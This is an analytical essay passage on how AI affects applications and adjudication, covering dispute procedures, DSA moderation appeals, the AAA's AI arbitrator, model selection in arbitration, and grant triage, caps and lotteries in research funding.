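Prolific authors also benefit more. For authors with two papers, the correction cut the average squared error by 15 percent, from 2.55 to 2.17. For the two authors with 17 papers each, it cut the error by 54 percent, from 2.16 to 1.00. A newer version narrows this difference, with errors of 2.10 for the first group and 1.35 for the second. Coauthors may also disagree about which of their joint papers is better. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) found inconsistent comparisons in 30.7 percent of coauthor pairs.

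### What a lone résumé lacks

These methods need several informed people to report on the same thing, or one person to submit several things. A single résumé usually meets neither condition. If two applicants have never met, one's history gives no information about the other's, so P(b given a) equals P(b) and the peer prediction score is zero whatever either writes. Rival applicants could review each other's résumés, but they wouldn't know whether a claim like "three years of Go" was true. The isotonic mechanism can't correct the score of a single résumé because it relies on the applicant ranking several items.

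An employer can create some overlap by asking two former colleagues the same specific questions about a project. It should choose the colleagues from employment records, because referees picked by the applicant can agree on a story beforehand. In a dispute, overlap often exists already, since both parties may have witnessed the same events.

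## Disputes and appeals: when someone can answer back

Unlike a job applicant, each side in a dispute faces an opponent who usually knows about the same events and wants the opposite outcome. If a builder and a homeowner disagree about a bill, the homeowner will want to show the judge whatever the builder wants to hide.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between the parties makes up for an unsophisticated judge. Such a judge takes every document at face value and doesn't consider what a party left out. A lone applicant can mislead this judge by withholding unfavorable documents. But if two parties have sufficiently opposed interests and can prove the same facts, the judge reaches the same decision as one with full information.

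Suppose a homeowner owes a builder $10,000 under a contract, and the judge adjusts that amount for each fact a party proves. An email shows that the owner approved extra work worth $3,000. Photographs show cracked tiles that will cost $2,000 to replace. An inspection report shows that the builder finished late, which takes off $500. The right bill is $10,500. A judge who heard only the builder would set it at $13,000, and one who heard only the owner would set it at $7,500. When both take part, the builder presents the email, the owner presents the photographs and the report, and the judge can get to $10,500 just by adding up the adjustments.

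A wrong figure always gives somebody a reason to speak. If the judge is about to name a figure that is too high, the owner can bring it down by showing everything, and the builder can raise one that is too low in the same way.

Some language models are bad at noticing what is missing, as Roy and colleagues found with résumés. An opponent can help an AI judge by pointing out the omission.

### Hidden facts, forgeries and unequal budgets

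The argument fails if only one side knows a fact. Suppose the builder's supplier had warned him by email that the tiles were faulty, which entitles the owner to another $1,500 off and makes the right bill $9,000. The owner doesn't know about the email and the builder won't mention it, so the judge still sets the bill at $10,500. A more sophisticated judge could order the builder to hand over his correspondence with the supplier and assume the worst if he refused, but it would first have to suspect that the correspondence existed.

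Easy forgery causes a different problem. Suppose the owner uses an image generator to add cracks to the photographs. If the builder took his own pictures of the finished floor, he can expose the fakes. His checking helps the judge because he knows more about the floor and has a strong reason to look for forgeries. If he took no pictures, he can only deny the cracks, which he could also do if they were real. If he responds with forged pictures of his own, neither set helps the judge decide.

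Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked, however. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal process in which evidence works because the cost of producing it depends on how the party behaved. In this model, evidence that nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice even when it is available. The process is meant to deter bad behaviour rather than find the truth, but the condition on cost resembles Spence's. Image generators and language models weaken this kind of evidence when they make a fake as easy to produce as the real thing.

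The parties may also differ in skill or money. If proving the cracks takes a $2,500 expert report, the owner has no reason to buy it to save $2,000, and the judge sets the bill at $12,500. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that reaching a given level of justice costs society less when the parties investigate. But each side's wealth then limits what it spends, which can lead to large inequalities.

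Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a judge who sees only each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages everything. They find that neither is always better. Suppose a repair costs $5,000, and a surveyor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $2,000 to $8,000. Each side commissions nine estimates and shows only the one most favourable to it. A judge who takes the midpoint is typically about $400 off, much like an investigator who averages all 18. But if the claimant can afford nine estimates and the other side only one, the midpoint is $1,200 too high on average.

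Language models could narrow that gap in some cases by letting a party without a lawyer search thousands of pages for the one that helps their case, but the party would still have to pay for the surveyor.

### Advocates or a neutral investigator

A judge could investigate the facts itself instead of relying on the parties. Lawyers call this the inquisitorial procedure, as opposed to the adversarial one. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) assumes that the arbitrator's own investigation is on average as informative as what the two parties know, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better because it lets the arbitrator choose who bears the burden of proof.

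Suppose users are right in half of all disputes over suspended accounts. Suppose also that a platform that is right can prove it from its logs 90 percent of the time, while a user who is right can prove it only 30 percent of the time. When neither side proves anything, the judge should rule for the user, because a platform with a good case would probably have produced its logs. The judge then makes mistakes in 5 percent of cases. Putting the burden of proof on the user instead would raise that to 35 percent.

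Suppose a neutral investigator finds the truth 60 percent of the time, which is the average of the rates at which the two sides can prove a good case, and otherwise tosses a coin. The investigator then makes mistakes in 20 percent of cases. The adversarial procedure makes fewer mistakes here because the judge knows which side has the better records. In this simplified version, the two procedures would tie if both sides could prove a good case equally often.

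*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two opposing advocates have more incentive to search for evidence than one investigator covering both sides. Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds 40 percent of the time, evidence on both sides cancels out, and the investigator gets a bonus only if the findings change the outcome. Searching one side changes the outcome 40 percent of the time and searching both changes it 48 percent of the time, so the second search adds only 8 percentage points to the investigator's chance of a bonus. An advocate who gets the same bonus for winning, and whose opponent also searches, raises their chance from zero to 24 percent by searching, which is three times the investigator's gain from the second search. The drawback is that advocates hide whatever they find against their own side.

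This argument is weaker for AI judges, because an AI investigator doesn't need a bonus to read the whole file. Shin's point about the burden of proof still applies, because a model can't read records that nobody gives it.

Experiments with AI debaters show that, under good conditions, having an opponent argue back can help a judge reach the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without a debate, and human judges did so 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent. But the debaters were about equally skilled, both had the whole story, and software confirmed their quotations. Real disputes often lack at least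 one of these conditions.

### Who writes what in a moderation appeal

Suppose a platform removes a post because it contains a slur. The author appeals and writes that they quoted the slur to condemn it. The person who reported the post may know that the author used the same slur against them earlier in the thread. The platform's logs contain the thread, any edits to the post and the account's earlier violations.

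Together, these three sources would meet Milgrom and Roberts's conditions fairly well, but an appeal usually has only one author. The reporter, who is the natural opponent, has normally dropped out by this stage, and the platform is defendant, record keeper and judge.

Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to let users complain about a decision free of charge for at least six months after it is made. The right covers people whose posts or accounts the platform restricted or whose reports it rejected. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. An AI judge can therefore sort complaints and draft answers, but it can't decide a complaint on its own.

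The Act doesn't require the platform to hear from the reporter when an author appeals a removal, or from the author when a reporter appeals a decision to leave a post up. A platform could still send the reporter the specific factual claims in an author's appeal and ask for a response. It would have to hide the reporter's identity, since some reporters have good reason to fear the author.

Moderation has one advantage over hiring because the main evidence existed before the dispute began. An appellant can use a language model to improve their statement but not to change the post. Where the post settles the matter, as with an obvious threat, a better-written statement makes little difference. It matters more when the decision depends on context that only the author can supply, such as what they meant by a joke.

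### What outside reviewers find

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body can't impose its decision on the platform, though both sides must engage in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Its staff could review the content in 2,907 cases, and they overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of those.

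| Decision in dispute | Cases with the content reviewed | Overturned after review | Cases decided without the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two thirds |
| Reported post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About a third |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Nearly all |

These rates show that an outside reader who applies the platform's own policies often disagrees with it. They don't measure how often platforms get moderation wrong, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Disagreement also varied with the kind of rule. Among reported posts that platforms had left up, the reviewers disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of hate speech cases but only 31 percent of misinformation cases.

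In 72 percent of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe had no content to review. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the body can rule for the user by default. This puts the burden of proof on the side with the logs, in line with Shin's argument. But a platform's silence is evidence of a weak case only if staying silent would hurt it. The ruling doesn't bind the platform, so even one with a strong case gains little by proving it. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't locate the content, or send only the text of the user's profile.

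A default ruling is almost no evidence of who was right. The body sided with the platform in about two thirds of the few suspension cases it could review. If the other cases were similar, most default rulings went to users who would have lost on the evidence, although platforms may have sent material mainly when they expected to win. Automatically restoring an account unless the platform supplies the content would give platforms a reason to supply it, but would also restore some dangerous accounts whose records the platform had lost.

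Winning on the evidence also doesn't guarantee that the platform will act. Three civil society organisations obtained more than 1,000 decisions about reported posts, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

### Appeals in large numbers

Appeals compete for reviewers' time, though not for a limited number of places. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Some of the growth came from new platforms and a new right to challenge suspensions, and some came from organisations that file in bulk.

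AI can increase the number of complaints even when people don't use it to write them. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints, up from 2,264 the year before. The increase was partly due to AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who ask for help with the EU administration. Some of these people presumably had good complaints and didn't know where to send them.

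Bulk filing isn't a sign of weak claims either. Where reviewers saw the content in disputes from the three civil society organisations, they overturned the platform's decision 68 percent of the time, slightly more than the 63 percent for all disputes about posts left up. Another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around one football match and won all 20 that reviewers had examined by the time of the report.

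A judge that penalised repetitive or mass-produced appeals would therefore reject many good ones. The filer's past success rate is a better guide. Similarly, Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to temporarily stop processing their complaints.

### An AI arbitrator with two opposing parties

Arbitration is closer to the case that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, because each party can answer the other's submissions. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025. It was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The tool now also handles commercial cases. It covers two-party disputes that can be decided from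 documents alone, and both parties have to agree to use it.

The procedure below combines American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) with the description on its page *AI Arbitrator*.

1. The claimant submits evidence and arguments, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days.
2. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and both parties can comment on the summaries.
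3. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews and edits the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The AI and the human may consider only what the parties submit, so accuracy depends on how well each party can prove the facts that help it. Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because both sides often hold the contract, the invoices and the emails about changes. Even there, a supplier's private warning to one side would stay hidden.

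Letting the parties comment on the summaries makes good use of their opposing interests. If the AI overlooks the owner's photographs, the owner will complain. But the parties don't see the analysis of key issues or the draft award, so only the human arbitrator checks the steps in which the AI weighs the evidence. Tests by Roy and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasons can contain errors that support a wrong decision. Giving both parties a few days to comment on the draft would add two readers with a motive to find such errors, though it would also cause some delay and draw many complaints from the losing side.

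Human review also matters legally. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented citation.

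There is little evidence yet on how well the tool works. The American Arbitration Association advertises that it cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and resolves disputes 20 to 25 percent faster. But the association gave nearly the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), and attributed them to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The figures also measure only speed and cost, not whether the awards are right.

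Faster reading by the AI can shorten only part of the process. The rules allow the parties 40 business days, or eight weeks, for the initial response and the three submissions, before they comment on the summaries. The American Arbitration Association projected that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would require the parties to finish early.

The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which applies the same kind of reasoning to one party's submission and predicts an outcome. The simulator is meant to build trust, but it also lets a party test different versions of its argument, as applicants can with a copy of their judge, and refuse the AI arbitrator if every version loses. Wording that happens to sway the model is harder for an opponent to answer than a bad argument. Limiting simulations per dispute would reduce this testing, and agreeing to the AI arbitrator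 in the original contract would prevent a party from backing out after an unfavorable prediction.

### Choosing the model that decides

A party that can't influence the judge may still be able to choose it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test of AI models on 99 real disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers. Panels of online jurors had already decided the disputes, which involved problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Each model received the same files and decision rules as the jurors.

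| Model | Decisions for the customer, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The human jurors' results were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's. The two Claude versions disagreed on 11 cases, and in ten of them the newer version switched from the customer to the company. If the changes had been random, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 1 percent of the time.

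The difference came mostly from the burden of proof. In one case, a customer challenged a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one also found the company's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim. By Shin's argument, the older version had the better rule because the company holds the authentication records.

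The authors all work with Kleros, the company that supplied the jurors. Their test can't show which model was right, since nobody knows the true answer in each case, but it does show how much a company could gain by naming a model in its terms of service. Choosing ChatGPT over Opus 4.7 would have cut the customers' wins from 14 to 3, and the terms would still have looked neutral. Even a contract that names a model fairly can come to favor one side when the developer updates the model.

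Wolters Kluwer's contributors suggest lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a right to object, and large panels of models. Disclosure is easy and would let customers' advocates run the same kind of test. Panels would still have any leanings their members share. A majority vote of the three models above would have found for the customer in at most seven of the 99 cases, half as many as Opus 4.7 alone.

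It would be more effective to take the choice of model away from the parties and to state the burden of proof in the instructions rather than leave it to each model. An independent institution could test several models on past disputes, approve those that apply the stated burden correctly, and draw one at random after a case begins. It should also lock the model version when the claimant files. The American Arbitration Association applies the version of its rules in force at filing, but those rules contain no such provision for the model.

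## Too many applications: caps, triage and lotteries in research funding

A decision rule affects who applies as well as who wins, because people apply only when their chance of winning is worth the work. This effect is strong in research funding, where budgets are fixed and a proposal used to take days or weeks to write.

### When applying gets easier

Suppose a funder offers 100 grants, each worth 400 hours of effort to the winner, and all potential applicants are equally good. If N people apply, each has a 100/N chance of winning, worth 40,000/N hours. People keep applying until that value falls to the hours needed to write a proposal. If a proposal takes 40 hours, 1,000 people apply and one in ten wins. If a language model cuts the work to 4 hours, 10,000 people apply and one in a hundred wins.

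Applicants spend 40,000 hours in total either way. Those hours are worth as much as the grants, so applicants as a group gain nothing when applications become easier to write. In the earlier example of application letters, strong applicants benefited from the effort they saved, but only because the number of applicants stayed the same.

The funder, meanwhile, has ten times as many proposals to review. If reviewers spend a total of nine hours on each one, reviewing time rises from 9,000 hours to 90,000, more than twice what the grants are worth.

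The effort of applying also used to deter people with poor chances. If a 5 percent chance of funding is worth 20 hours of work to someone, they won't apply when a proposal takes 40 hours but will when it takes 4.

If the funder could limit entry to 1,000 proposals of 4 hours each, applicants would spend only 4,000 hours in total, and the grants would be worth 36,000 hours more than that. Limiting entry is hard, though, mainly because the funder has to decide who may enter.

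In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) model applicants who choose how much work to put into a proposal. The funder doesn't want proposals for their own sake, so time spent on them is mostly time taken from research. Gross and Bergstrom find that the lost research can be comparable to the scientific value of all the funded projects, especially when few applicants can win. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, a scheme with few awards can hold science back. They suggest partial lotteries or funding researchers for their past success.

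### How fast applications are growing

The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, up 60 percent from 4,807 in the previous round. With at most 373 grants available, the success rate will be about 4.8 percent, down from 8.8 percent. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, lists AI writing tools as one possible cause among several. Applications from outside the European Union also rose, and the ERC widened eligibility from 2 to 7 years after the PhD to 0 to 10 years.

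That last change could account for the whole increase. It widened the window from five years to ten, so applications would have doubled if researchers in the added years had applied at the same rate as the others. They probably apply less often, since few people are ready to lead a project right after a PhD, but the ERC's figures are still poor evidence of an AI effect.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent. The share of applications that fell short of the quality threshold dropped from 20 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in 2025. One would expect such a drop if AI were improving the weakest proposals,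 but 2018 is well before ChatGPT, so part of the drop may have other causes.

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote up the analysis, say it is too early to say how much of the increases AI has caused. Funding is also scarcer in some countries, which gives researchers more reason to apply. The increases are far smaller than the tenfold rise in the example, partly because a good proposal still takes considerable work and the number of eligible people is limited.

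Researchers seem to have a reason to use AI to write proposals. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study of proposals that two large American universities sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation from 2021 to 2025. Proposals with heavier AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, and their ideas differed less from previously funded work. The study can't show that AI caused either difference. If it did, each applicant gains by using AI, but the funder sees a narrower range of ideas.

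Reviewers are already hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, by Sandström and Thelwall (2026), reports that people decline nine out of ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. At that rate, a funder has to send about 30 invitations to get three reviews of one proposal.

### How well language models score proposals

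The best evidence on using AI for this work is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had six open models score 2,267 applications to four UK funding calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, did best. They ran it ten times on each application, varying the instructions slightly, and averaged the scores.

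Human judgement came in two stages. Invited experts reviewed individual proposals, and then members of a funding panel scored the ones that did well. The table shows how closely the rankings matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Comparison | Expert reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma with one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Gemma with the people's average | 0.26 | 0.17 |

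Gemma was therefore only a little worse than an extra reviewer, but much worse than an extra panel member. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains part of their agreement. When Gemma chose which of two proposals was better, its choice matched the reviewers' average score 57 to 61 percent of the time.

Gemma's raw scores were less useful than its rankings. On a scale of 1 to 6, its averages were higher than the reviewers' and varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 compared with 0.8. A funder that kept the pass mark it used with human reviewers would let too many proposals through.

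These results may understate what AI can do, because the models saw only two sections of each application and confidentiality rules limited the researchers to models that could run inside UKRI's secure system. Today's strongest models may do better. Stanford Impact Labs, which receives about 70 letters of interest a year, reports in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* that AI supported decisions comparable to those of human reviewers at a tenth of the cost. But *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find faults planted in real proposals, and Thelwall and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the models can offer reviewers useful suggestions but not replace them.

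The results may also overstate how well AI would do in actual use. Some applicants in 2023 may have written with ChatGPT, but they were writing for human reviewers, and nobody had tuned a proposal to score well with Gemma 3, which came out in 2025. Applicants could now build much the same judge themselves, because the model is free to download and the researchers took its instructions from UKRI's published criteria.

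A funder that used Gemma's ranking to reject half of all proposals would lose about 32 percent of those that reviewers would put in the top tenth, compared with 50 percent if it rejected half at random. The 32 percent estimate treats the reviewers' average as the right answer and assumes that scores follow bell curves.

If half the applicants rehearse against a copy of the model and raise their scores by one standard deviation, the cutoff rises. A top-tenth proposal whose author didn't rehearse then has only a 48 percent chance of making the cutoff, compared with 69 percent for a typical rehearsed proposal. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of experts.

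### The CRANE call

CRANE, a UKRI-funded network of British cybersecurity researchers, used AI to triage grant proposals in 2026. Its call for pilot projects offered about £580,000, enough for eleven grants at the maximum of £50,000. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any human read them.

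Applicants had received some warning. CRANE (2026) told them in the call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. A slide from CRANE's June briefing mentioned possible AI use in evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The web page for the call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, didn't mention that possibility.

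CRANE listed seven criteria for reviewers and panel members, including research quality, deliverability and value for money. It didn't explain in any of these places whether a tool would score proposals on the same criteria, how it would weight them or where the cutoff would be. It also didn't warn applicants that a tool alone could reject an application. "Initial assessment" could cover triage, but applicants would reasonably have expected an accountable reviewer to read their proposals, and half of them didn't get one.

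After the protests, CRANE committed to reviewing every application again, not just the rejected ones, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October. The first projects were due to start that month. The new reviews would take up whatever reviewing time the tool had saved.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI might decide alone on small grants, where expert time costs too much relative to the award. This gives some support to what CRANE did, but someone could still have read each proposal the tool marked for rejection. CRANE limited its largest proposals to 4,000 words, which take about 20 minutes to read, so reading them would have cost a small fraction of what a full review costs.

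The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses AI to flag biomedical proposals with poor prospects, and two human experts then quickly review each flagged proposal. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts agree with the AI. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round. The foundation rejected 76 of them and kept the other 46 because at least one expert thought they deserved a full review.

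Flagging fewer proposals also helps. La Caixa's AI flagged 17 percent. In the example with Gemma's ranking, rejecting the lowest 17 percent would lose about 7 percent of the top tenth, even if nobody checked the flagged proposals.

The ERC, by contrast, forbids its reviewers to let AI assess a proposal's merit, even on their own computers. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), also forbid reading an AI summary instead of the full proposal. Reviewers may use AI to polish the language of their reviews or look up a topic. This keeps people responsible for the assessment, and applicants have no AI judge to write for. But the ERC's reviewers must read 60 percent more proposals themselves, and Thorne and colleagues warn that letting only applicants use AI risks worse reviews or longer waits.

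### Limiting who can apply

The simplest limit is a cap on applications per person. Since September 2025 the NIH has allowed each lead researcher at most six applications a year, after finding that some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. This cap is easy to enforce because the NIH only has to count applications. The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, a ban that Rees and Wilsdon call impossible to enforce.

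A cap of six stops a few people from sending huge numbers of applications, but not growth that comes from many people each sending one or two more. A tighter cap has more effect. It also gives the funder information, because a researcher with three ideas who may submit only one has to pick the best, and usually knows better than the reviewers which that is. CRANE allowed one proposal per lead researcher and still received more than it was willing to have people read.

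Some funders restrict second attempts instead. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council doesn't let applicants resubmit a rejected proposal unless it invites them to. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* objected that this creates "single points of failure" in a process that is often random. Low agreement between reviewers supports this objection. Suppose a funder averages three reviews, any two of which correlate at 0.24, and funds the top tenth of proposals. If disagreement between reviewers is just noise, a proposal that belongs in the top tenth will be rejected slightly more than half the time, and a ban on resubmission would deny it a second chance.

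Quotas for institutions leave universities to choose which applications to submit. Salmon (2026) gives two UKRI examples in his explainer *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. One doctoral scheme accepted a single lead application from each organisation, and another set limits based on the number of research staff. Quotas reliably reduce what the funder has to read, but they may not save applicants any effort.

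In the free-entry example, suppose universities share 1,000 places and each proposal takes 4 hours to write. A place gives a one-in-ten chance of a grant worth 400 hours, so it is worth 36 hours after subtracting the writing time. If universities award places through open internal competitions, staff will spend up to 36,000 hours competing for them, which brings total effort back to 40,000 hours once writing is included. The quota saves effort only if universities choose using what they already know about their staff. They often know a good deal, but they can also favour senior or well-connected people. A UKRI-commissioned review of peer review found anecdotal evidence that some institutions are inexperienced at this kind of selection.

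### UKRI's eight measures

UKRI wants to at least halve its grant processing time by 2031. In September 2026, it announced eight measures that would begin in October. One is to use limits on applications more actively, in partnership with research organisations. Another is to concentrate funding for government priorities on larger, longer awards.

Larger awards may reduce applications less than UKRI hopes. If the funder in the example offered 50 grants worth 800 hours each instead of 100 worth 400, the number of applicants would stay the same, because each would have half the chance of winning twice as much. Larger grants might require longer proposals, which would reduce the number of applications but not the total effort. Longer grants do let winners wait longer before applying again. Salmon adds that they raise the stakes of each application and may suit some fields badly, quoting Hetan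 Shah, the head of the British Academy, on the humanities and social sciences.

UKRI will use distributed peer review more often, test whether its own staff can reject weak applications early, and interview applicants for higher-risk awards. Interviews are the most direct response to AI-written proposals because they test whether applicants understand what they submitted. Limiting them to higher-risk awards keeps their number manageable.

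Two more measures let programme directors choose assessment methods to suit each scheme and test weighted criteria, so that a scheme's strategic aims count alongside excellence.

The last is a trial that compares an AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions UKRI made. This is a much safer start than CRANE's, since no one will lose a grant because of the AI's mistakes. But past applicants weren't writing for an AI judge, so the trial will probably make AI look more reliable than it would be in use. UKRI could correct for this by paying researchers to rewrite some weak applications to raise their AI scores, then measuring how many pass.

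### Drawing lots

None of the eight measures is a lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Like noisy scoring, this reduces the advantage of a slightly better score.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 grants, and a grant is worth 400 hours of work to each applicant. If the funder ranks them strictly, moving from 101st place to 100th is worth the full 400 hours. If it picks winners at random from the top 500, reaching the top 500 gives an applicant a one-in-five chance of a grant, which is worth 80 hours, and improving the application further adds nothing.

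The table compares several bars, assuming three reviewers score each proposal and agree with each other as much as reviewers did in the UK data. The third column shows the average gain to an applicant who raises their score by a tenth of a standard deviation without knowing where they will rank. The last shows how many standard deviations the winners' true merit is above the average applicant's.

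| Rule | Chance above the bar | Reward for a little polish | Winners' merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 100 | 100% | 7.0 hours | 1.22 |
| Draw from the top 200 | 50% | 5.6 hours | 0.98 |
| Draw from the top 500 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 0.56 |
| Draw from the top 800 | 12.5% | 1.4 hours | 0.24 |
| Draw from everyone | 10% | 0 | 0 |

When scores follow a bell curve and a fixed number of grants is awarded by score alone, any rule that reduces the reward for polish, including a lottery, reduces the winners' merit advantage over the average applicant by the same proportion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how closely scores correlate with merit. If gaming halved that correlation, drawing winners at random from the top 500 rather than funding the top 100 would lower their merit by 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.67, while the reward for polish would fall as much as before.

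The effect of a lottery depends heavily on how many applications qualify for it. If 95 percent pass a funder's quality threshold, as in RoRI's 2025 figures, a draw among those that pass is almost a pure lottery. The *Nature* report on the ERC discusses a draw within a small group of leading proposals. If the ERC drew its 373 winners from the best 746, it would lose only about 15 percent of the benefit of strict ranking, and reviewers wouldn't have to choose between nearly equal proposals. But the reward for polish would also fall by only 15 percent.

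A lottery doesn't reduce the number of applications either. In the free-entry example, 10,000 people still apply when a proposal takes 4 hours, and a low bar attracts applicants who would have no chance under strict ranking. A funder that uses a lottery therefore still needs a cap.

Trials have mostly measured whether researchers accept lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas, since 2013. In a survey of applicants that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63 percent of the 126 who responded found this acceptable and 25 percent didn't. Only 40 percent supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Applicants also said the lottery hadn't reduced the time they spent on their proposals, since the proposals still had to qualify for the draw. The British Academy began drawing lots for small grants in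 2022 and reported a more diverse group of winners. None of these results shows whether projects chosen by lot produce worse research.
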